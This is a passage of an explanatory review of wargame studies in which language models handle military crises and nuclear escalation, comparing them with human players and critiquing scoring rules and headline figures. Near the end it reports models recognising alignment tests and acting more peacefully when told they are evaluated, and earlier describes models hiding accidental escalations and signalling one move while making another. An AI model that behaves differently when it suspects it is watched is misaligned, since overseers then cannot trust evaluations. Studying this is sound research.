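| GPT-3.5 | Hold fire unless fired upon | Increase weapons production; call up reserves or draft civilians |
| GPT-4 | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI choose targets and a person fire | Increase weapons production; gather intelligence at home |
| GPT-4o | Hold fire unless fired upon; let the AI choose targets and a person fire | Increase weapons production; use special forces or covert operations |

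### Whether the models were more aggressive

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, describes the models in the comparison as "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Lamparth and colleagues claim only that the models *can* be more aggressive, and their results show the models to be more aggressive in some respects and less in others.

In the first move, GPT-4 and GPT-4o relied more on the AI weapon than the experts did, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless attacked. These choices are compatible because a crew can let the AI pick targets and still not shoot first. In the second move, Lamparth and colleagues found no clear pattern. They had been more definite about the first move in their conference version, where they described the models as readier to escalate and reported that GPT-3.5 favoured fully automatic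 fire more than the experts did. They no longer report that preference in the later version, which includes twice as many experts.

Lamparth and colleagues measured overall aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, adjusted for the total number of actions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they gave a team's choices without first writing a discussion. Writing one made them more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

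The measure counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending, deterring and gathering intelligence, so a team could score high without attacking anyone. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

One result does support the common summary. After teams chose de-escalatory actions in the first move, the probability of aggressive actions in the second was 65 per cent for the experts, 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is well within the margin of error.

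Including the president's priorities in the prompt also made the models more willing to use force, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 chose each of two options for holding fire 24 points less often. The models may have been following the ranking, which put avoiding escalation last, after protecting service members and ships. All the experts received the priorities, so the effect on them is unknown.

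In another game, GPT-4 was clearly more cautious than the human players. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame held at George Mason University in December 2023, based on a Taiwan scenario from Stanford's Hoover Institution. A committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 each advised the US government, while staff played China against both. The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures.

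China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack, which would make this a failure of deterrence. But the comparison comes from one game, and the Americans playing China were not fully separated from the human committee's meetings, so they may have reacted to what they knew about its members as well as to its moves.

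### Teams that did not argue

The simulated discussions barely resembled a real meeting. In Lamparth and colleagues' examples, most players spoke once, stated a preferred option and agreed with earlier speakers. The only doubts were brief ones about the AI weapon's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, but the players still rarely disagreed.

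The discussions did affect the models' choices, however. When the discussions were longer, the models chose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts, and chose the most passive options less often. If the models' choices had been fixed before the discussion, its length would have made no difference.

Lamparth and colleagues varied the age, gender and professional background in the players' descriptions, then tried teams made up entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". They found no statistically significant difference in either move for any of the three models. A planner could not have used these simulations to learn how a hawkish government would act differently from a cautious one.

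This is surprising because single sentences about winning or fairness changed how later models played Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, and the president's priorities changed choices in this game. The models seem to have responded to instructions about the task but not to descriptions of the people they were simulating. One model wrote all six parts, which may have contributed. Lamparth and colleagues suggest giving each player a separate model, perhaps with extra training for the role, but did not test this.

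### Eight simulated nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an earlier simulation without human players in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had copies of the same model run eight fictional nations, which could react to one another over 14 simulated days. They tested five models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training.

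The nations had colours for names and histories loosely based on real countries. Some wanted to change the international order and others to preserve it. Each day, every nation wrote its private reasoning and then, besides sending messages, chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 acted as umpire and summarised the consequences, and all the nations read the summary before the next day. The prompt described the consequences as real and did not mention a simulation.

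Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times from each of three starting scenarios: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. To compare the runs, they assigned points to actions using an escalation ladder, which orders them from concession through conventional force to nuclear war.

| Kind of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping things as they are | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
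| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The escalation score for a day is the average of the eight nations' point totals for that day. One nuclear attack adds 60 points to the attacker's total and 7.5 to the average, and offsetting it takes 30 de-escalatory actions. The models were not shown the points.

The next table gives the results from the neutral starting point. The last two columns are percentages of all actions.

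| Model | Average escalation score | Violent | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

A model can score high without acting violently. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, partly because it took about 37 non-violent escalatory actions per simulation, compared with 7 for Llama 2 Chat. The score combines many small provocations and a few grave ones into one total, although a government would probably worry much more about the grave ones.

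Escalation was often sudden. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern behind the jumps. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 over the simulation. Average scores rose for every model from every starting point, but most of these increases were too small to rule out chance. Military strength also grew throughout, although nations could have disarmed, which would have improved their political stability.

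GPT-4-Base, which lacks the post-training that models normally get before companies sell them, carried out about 20 nuclear strikes per simulation. Its explanation for one strike was that it had the weapons and should use them. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in any of the three scenarios, which suggests that post-training greatly reduced their use.

Rivera and colleagues consider it unusual by human standards that the models de-escalated so little, but they base this on other wargames with different rules. Their study had no human players, so it can rank the five models but can't show whether any of them escalated more than people would have. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on their design to study legal and moral harm as well as escalation.

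### Changing the instructions

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could make such a simulation less warlike. They kept the eight nations, the 14 days, the 27 actions and the escalation score, but used only the neutral starting point. All the nations ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, again with no human players.

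The first change lowered the temperature to make the model's choices less random. Three other changes, tested separately from the first, each added about fifty words or fewer to the prompt. One summarised research on escalation, for example that an opponent may misread a military move. Another told the model to consider, before acting, how to pursue its aims without provoking unwanted reactions. The third told it to consider how to de-escalate before acting. Each version was run ten times.

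| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | just under 6 | 8% |
| Reflection on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model used nuclear weapons occasionally under the original prompt and never when the prompt required it to reflect on de-escalation. Violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent both with the de-escalation prompt and at the lowest temperature. The nations still escalated as the game went on. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 with the original settings, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt.

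Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that the escalation was not a fixed property of the model. It is less surprising that a model de-escalates when told to think about de-escalation. Pal and colleagues' models similarly cooperated when told to be saints. The summary of research, which gave the model advice but no task, had little effect.

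Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have received an excellent score. This omission may matter, because in Jaffer and Jones's game China attacked the more cautious committee.

Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral 7B as a hard test because it had less safety training than the earlier models, and they expected it to escalate faster. But under the original prompt it scored 6.37, below the 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' simulations. It is an open question whether the same changes would restrain a model that starts with a higher score.

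Wording still strongly affects the answers of 2026 models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how willing they were to start a war to force another government to change its policy. The task was a single decision with no opponent, so it was not a wargame, and no people took part. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models averaged 20.7. When the prompt began with a statement that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

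The added sentence also changed what the decision depended on. The chance of winning was the most important consideration for 17 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. Civilian deaths came first for the other twelve, mainly because the chance of winning had lost influence. A model may therefore act more peacefully when researchers tell it that it is in a safety test than when a general uses it.

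### Newer games with human players

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with national security experts for models newer than GPT-4o. The closest is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which has students as its human players. It uses four simulations from university courses in the United States, on the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students played one state or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round. Six models were given the same background material and options.

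The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students, in per cent.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Each choice had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would agree with the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Four models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

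Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the students had heard and discussed the first round's results before the second, while the models apparently hadn't seen them because they had to give both rounds' choices in a single reply. The human baseline also includes only roughly one group's decision for each question, and another group of students might have agreed with the first no more often than the models did.

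Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models still justified their choices mostly by citing stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom cited defeating or outmanoeuvring an opponent. Agreement between the models and the students was highest in the wildfire simulation, where the players' interests conflicted least, and lowest in the Arctic one.

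*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a November 2025 game in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries played the alliance, and a model, which the report calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns, or about a day. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged video of the incident. The officers then disagreed over whether to press on or hold back.

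The officers and outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic, but they thought the model was too measured. It never made a nuclear threat, took a wild risk or overreacted to a humiliation, all of which the specialists thought a Russian leader might do. Wolfe attributes this restraint partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in detail but not its president's temperament. No human team played Russia under the same instructions, so the game can't show whether experts in that role would have taken more risks.

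## Simulated nuclear crises and the causes of escalation

The model that played Russia in Wolfe's game never made a nuclear threat, but at least one side brought up using nuclear weapons in all 21 of the simulated crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes in *AI Arms and Influence*. The only players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

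### How a turn works

Each model leads one of two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The first has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the second has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Seven scenarios give reasons for the crisis, such as a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals or reports that the other side is about to attack.

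A turn has three stages. The model first reflects on the situation and how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly declares what it intends to do (the signal) and chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both players choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other until the next turn.

The actions come from an escalation ladder of 30 options. The models read a description of each option but don't see its number, which the program uses to work out the result.

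| Options | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender; a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 | |
| 11 kinds of non-nuclear pressure | 3 to 100 | Formal protest; all-out conventional war |
| 4 nuclear signals and threats | 125 to 350 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration; a test explosion |
| 3 kinds of limited nuclear attack | 450 to 725 | A tactical strike on a military target |
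| 2 threats of strategic attack | 850 and 950 | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 | Attacking the capital and population centres |

The player who chose the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces. A lead of five points of territory wins the game outright. Otherwise, whoever holds more territory when time runs out wins.

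When a player chooses an action of 125 or more, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program replaces it with one that is one to three steps higher. Only that player knows that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent about one, although the prompts raised the possibility, and the opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

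### Thresholds, and who crossed them

The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level. A game between two copies of the same model counts twice, so each percentage is out of 14.

| Model | Nuclear signal (125 or more) | Tactical level (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
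| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The last column represents three events, all in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the program raised both to 1000.

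Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. The paper counts ten times that Claude reached a level of exactly 850, which it describes as Claude's ceiling. In one explanation, Claude wrote that this threat would show resolve without using strategic weapons.

The models sometimes de-escalated by using less force, but none chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 per cent.

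### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

In nine games, the players knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline in the scenario | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
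| Appearances in which it reached 450 or more | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

Claude, by contrast, did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games against other models, compared with all six when there was no deadline.

On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude and wrote in its explanation that there was "no future turn to recover". It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but saw certain defeat as the alternative, so it ordered a tactical strike and won. Claude had no later turn in which to retaliate, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

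Two of the four deadline scenarios also told the players that their state or government would be destroyed if they lost, and no scenario in the tournament appeared both with and without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect therefore can't be cleanly separated from that of other differences between the scenarios. Earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, in which nothing enforced the time limit, provide some support for the deadline explanation. GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds even though the prompt told it that survival depended on attacking first.

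### Signals and threats

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When their actions and signals differed, Claude usually did more than it had signalled and GPT-5.2 usually did less. Gemini did more about as often as it did less.

Payne interprets Claude's record as a deliberate strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. Claude's signals matched 84 per cent of its actions below 200, but only 27 per cent of those between 200 and 500, where it usually went further than it had said it would.

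Part of that drop may come from how the paper defines a match, which is any action within 50 points of the signal. Signaling military exercises (40) and then attacking deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as a match. But between 250 and 450 the options are 100 points apart, so going even one step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch.

According to the paper's detailed account of a turn, players saw an opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action, so a signal could build or damage a reputation but could not warn or mislead an opponent about the move in progress. In the game where an accident turned tactical strikes into strategic war, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical strikes and chose one. Gemini had predicted restraint and could not have seen the signal before choosing its own move.

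Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27 per cent of the time. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives this rate as 18 per cent in one place and 4 out of 28 (14 per cent) in another.

These figures measure compellence better than deterrence, because they count an opponent who stayed at the same level as a failure, while a deterrent threat succeeds if the opponent does not go further. The paper also gives no rate of de-escalation after turns without a threat, so 27 per cent could be higher or lower than usual.

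### What the 95 per cent measures

Most people who have heard of this study know it for one number. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the university's press release, applies 95 per cent to threats of nuclear strikes, to nuclear signalling by both sides and to tactical nuclear use. The confusion starts in the paper, where the same figure, 20 games out of 21, describes two different results:

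- In 20 games, both sides took at least one action of 125 or more. The mildest of these is an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration.
- In 20 games, at least one side reached 450 or more. The paper calls this tactical nuclear use.

Neither result is the share of games in which somebody made a nuclear threat or signal. That share was 100 per cent.

Most people quote the second result. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, a report on a technology news site, describes at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games. The paper doesn't quite establish that, because "450 or more" includes the two threats of strategic attack, at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so some of the 20 games may have had threats but no detonation.

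The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns without either copy going beyond a nuclear signal.

Counting whole games also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. The models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, but a game counts if one player makes one such choice on any turn, and games lasted 16 turns on average. The paper lists 28 choices of 450 or more that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or 11 per cent.

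### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring gives players a reason to escalate. Suppose the opponent launches a full conventional assault, which counts as 80. A player who responds by returning to pre-crisis positions (0) loses territory based on a gap of 80, while making the smallest concession (−5) widens the gap to 85. The concession therefore loses more territory than stopping does, and it brings no benefit unless the opponent also stops. Complete surrender loses the game. A player who wants to win therefore has no reason to choose any of the eight concessions against an opponent who seems likely to keep fighting.

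Unlike the two states in Fearon's model, the players in Payne's game can't settle on a border that lets both do well. Territory alone decides the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Destroyed forces matter only because they weaken a player in later turns. Every game produced a winner. The players' only shared interest under the rules is avoiding the mutual destruction that follows if both choose strategic war on the same turn.

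Threats in the simulation also work differently from threats between states. A government that makes a threat gains only if its opponent gives way. The simulation awards territory based on the gap between the two players' actions, whatever the opponent thinks of the threat. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was almost four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the other's cities (850) while the other chose a lesser nuclear threat (350), and the gap was large enough to win the game immediately.

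Another rule makes early nuclear use more valuable. Until one side has reached the tactical level, the program counts a threat of strategic attack as only 350. Payne designed this rule to preserve the difference between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them, but it also means that a side can win more with later threats after a tactical strike.

Real leaders have reasons for restraint that are missing in these simulations. The model decides alone, so no minister or general can object. No public suffers the consequences or turns against the government for starting a nuclear war. The audiences that appear in the scenarios mostly punish weakness. In the alliance scenario, for example, allies have said they will reconsider their commitments if the leader backs down.

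The prompt for the first-strike scenario tells both players that success requires "decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival prompt mentions the taboo on nuclear weapons but adds that a state facing destruction must consider every option. According to a complaint on the project's public code page, quoted in a Hacker News discussion of Payne's work, another line tells the models that nuclear options could be "important strategic tools".

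The rules rewarded the more aggressive models, but they don't fully explain the escalation, because the three models behaved differently under them. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of the alliance scenario without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated from the same starting point to threats against cities.

It is also unknown how people would have played. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the leaders in that history faced real deaths and could negotiate. People trying to win this game might use nuclear weapons just as readily, and only running it with human players could settle the question. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence institute RUSI, makes the related objection that such abstract scenarios reveal little about how real conflicts escalate. Its writer prefers specific scenarios,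 such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human wargames. The essay describes the aim as exploration, not prediction.

### Training text or the aim of the game

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, deal with threats, commitment and resolve. Most surveys and wargames on the subject concern situations in which leaders are already considering nuclear use. Much less has been published on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first strikes.

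Official statements add to the imbalance. A state that wants to deter its enemies has to sound willing to use its weapons, so its public doctrine exaggerates that willingness. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, whose records don't reach the training data. A model trained on public text may therefore overestimate how willing governments are to fight a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but don't claim to have tested it. They suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on it.

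League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect instead that the aim of the game causes escalation. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. Language models, which they don't name in their essay, played both sides with no human players. The models wrote their own moves rather than choosing from a list.

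In the first version, the models set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis became nuclear.

If the result holds, having nuclear weapons was not enough to make the models use them, and the models could use them without being given a list of nuclear options. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They stress that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because it gave the models no aims and let them choose their moves freely, and that they don't know which difference mattered.

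An effect of this kind would fit Pal and colleagues' finding that an instruction to maximise points made several cooperative models defect. But the contrast with Payne's study is less sharp than it looks, because Payne's program never stated an overall objective. The models inferred one from the scenarios and the territorial score, which GPT-5.2 called "the only victory metric".

Some evidence also supports the training-text explanation. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, the only version of GPT-4 that used nuclear weapons was the one without the usual post-training. League and Dawson themselves report that in a set of Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

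Training text alone can't easily explain why the same model is restrained in one scenario and aggressive in another, since GPT-5.2's training text was the same with and without a deadline. Payne hypothesizes that human feedback during post-training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that this restraint gives way when defeat looks certain. Payne notes that outsiders can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. Panda and Reddie describe Payne's hypothesis almost the other way round, as one in which human feedback produces escalation.

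The explanations are also compatible, because a model's objective may determine whether it tries to win, while its training text supplies its ideas about how states win.

### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose starting with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. Researchers would vary whether the model has a stated objective and, independently, whether it writes its own moves or picks from a list. A few hundred runs would be enough to compare the four resulting versions of the game. If the model escalated only when it had an objective, the results of earlier studies would mostly reflect how their games were designed.

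This would separate the effect of the objective from that of the list of options, but it would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a single model has a single body of training text. To test it, researchers could further train some copies of one open model on deterrence theory and others on accounts of restraint and negotiated endings, then run every copy with and without an objective. Copies trained on different texts should behave differently under the same instructions if the text matters. If only the objective matters, all of them should escalate when they have one and hold back when they don't.

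A third change would test whether the scoring affects escalation. In one version, a settlement could count as a success for both sides, while in another only the side with more territory would win. People should also play at least some of these versions. Otherwise the experiment could show what makes models escalate, but not whether they escalate more than people do.

### Single decisions instead of whole crises

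In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that models already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When a model is only an adviser, the relevant behavior is what it recommends to someone who describes a situation and asks for advice.

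Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put that question to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. No human players took part. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on published research and databases of past crises. Escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons, and responses to another state's nuclear programme.

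The researchers replace "Actor A" in the scenarios with different countries. They also add sentences to some versions about, for example, a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Each model answers each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, with the options in random order each time, for about 380,000 answers in all.

Each escalation scenario has five possible answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Because there is no correct answer, Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers that are either of the two nuclear options, with every scenario weighted equally.

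That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9 per cent.

These rates are far lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because they are shares of decisions, while Payne's figure is a share of games. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each one carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. This is only a rough estimate of how much the difference in counting matters, because decisions in a crisis aren't independent and one strike makes another more likely.

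The benchmark also provides evidence about the disputed causes of escalation. Two of the five options it gave models were nuclear, so random answers would have been nuclear 40 per cent of the time. Every model stayed well below that, so a list of options is not enough by itself to make models choose nuclear weapons most of the time. Payne's games also had an opponent and territory to win, which the benchmark lacks, and either could explain why models escalated more in those games.

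Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. This could reflect a stereotype from the training text or a reasonable judgement about a weak state with few other means of defence. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show which differences are appropriate. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the nuclear share for three models, so pressure like that in Payne's prompts does not affect every model the same way.

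The models differed more on some subjects than on others. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of models and found statistically significant differences in 27 of 28 pairs on escalation, 10 on arms control, 5 on responses to another state's programme, and none on whether to acquire nuclear weapons. So how a model behaves in simulated crises is a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions.

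The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. In a game of many turns, one different answer early on can change the rest of the game. Payne's tournament had only 21 games across seven scenarios and six pairings, and League and Dawson's comparison used a few runs of each version. Repeating either study with the same models could produce noticeably different crises.

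## Whether the results transfer to coercion between states

People use the choices models make in games like Payne's to draw conclusions about how governments behave in a crisis, and about how the models would behave if a government used them in one. Both kinds of conclusion depend on transfer, meaning that a result from a game also holds in the conflict it represents. The conclusions about models can be right even if models play nothing like people.

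The table lists what each conclusion assumes.

| Premise | Conclusion about states | Conclusion about models |
|---|---|---|
| The game has the structure of the conflict | Needed | Needed |
| The model's choice reflects a stable disposition | Needed | Needed |
| The people in the human baseline choose as leaders would | Needed | Not needed |
| Players treat points as they would treat lives | Needed | Needed |
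| The model has the same role in the game as in the crisis | Not needed | Needed |

The conclusion about states also assumes that models choose as people do. Some models match people's choices in one game or condition but differ greatly from them in another.

### The game and the conflict

The prisoner's dilemma has no threats, and Chupilkin's attack game has no stated payoffs. Payne's crises have no border that both sides could accept, whereas Fearon's model of war does. Researchers could fill each of these gaps by adding rules, but knowing which rules to add is harder because nobody can observe the payoffs in a real crisis.

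Suppose two rival states are both building missiles. If each would prefer that neither did, and builds only out of fear of the other, they are in a stag hunt, and reassurance could end the race. If each wants to be ahead whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone will not help. An outsider who sees only the missiles can't tell which game the states are in, so a researcher who chooses one is making an assumption about why they are building.

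A fixed list of actions can also leave out important moves. Jensen and colleagues tested this in their benchmark of nuclear decisions by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asking what the model would recommend instead. Models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on some condition. Coercion also depends on conditions, because threatening an opponent means saying what will happen if it does or doesn't do something, so a list that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out much of what coercion involves.

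The omission mattered less for escalation. Models proposed 40 alternatives across all subjects, and two specialists compared each with the answers on the original list. For 28, at least one specialist thought the alternative was closest to the answer the model had usually given before. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force.

Defenders of simple games can reply that a game only has to keep the feature whose effect the researcher wants to study. Quek's participants fought more often when they faced a commitment problem, which supports Fearon's explanation even though the experiment took place in a laboratory. This reply works for claims about the direction of an effect, such as whether first-strike advantages make war more likely, but not for claims about how often something happens. The 95 per cent figure in Payne's study depends on the scoring,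 the number of turns and the options, all of which the designer chose. League and Dawson saw restraint in two versions of their crisis and nuclear use in a third, after they gave one side a new objective.

### Stable dispositions and tests

A test can predict what a model will do in a crisis only if the model has some tendency that persists from the test to the crisis. Affonso's results show how much these tendencies can change between successive versions from the same company, so a government would need test results for the exact version it uses.

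Even a single version of a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs for 72 per cent of the escalation prompts, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for only 25 per cent. Across the eight models, 24 per cent of the prompts produced a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek chose nuclear options unusually often, and 78 per cent of those choices came from these mixed prompts. An official who received a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek might have received a non-nuclear one by asking again. Consistent models aren't necessarily safer, though. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also chose nuclear use most often.

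Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

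Noticing a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. When Chupilkin added a sentence about alignment testing to a prompt, every model became less willing to start a war. The drop ranged from 5 points out of 100 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell from 27 to almost zero. Someone who saw only the near-zero average would think that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an absolute objection to starting wars.

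*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) helps to explain which part of such a sentence matters. Hsu and Arnesen, of OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks, not wargames, in which the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. In a further experiment, telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for made a large one. True and false statements of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

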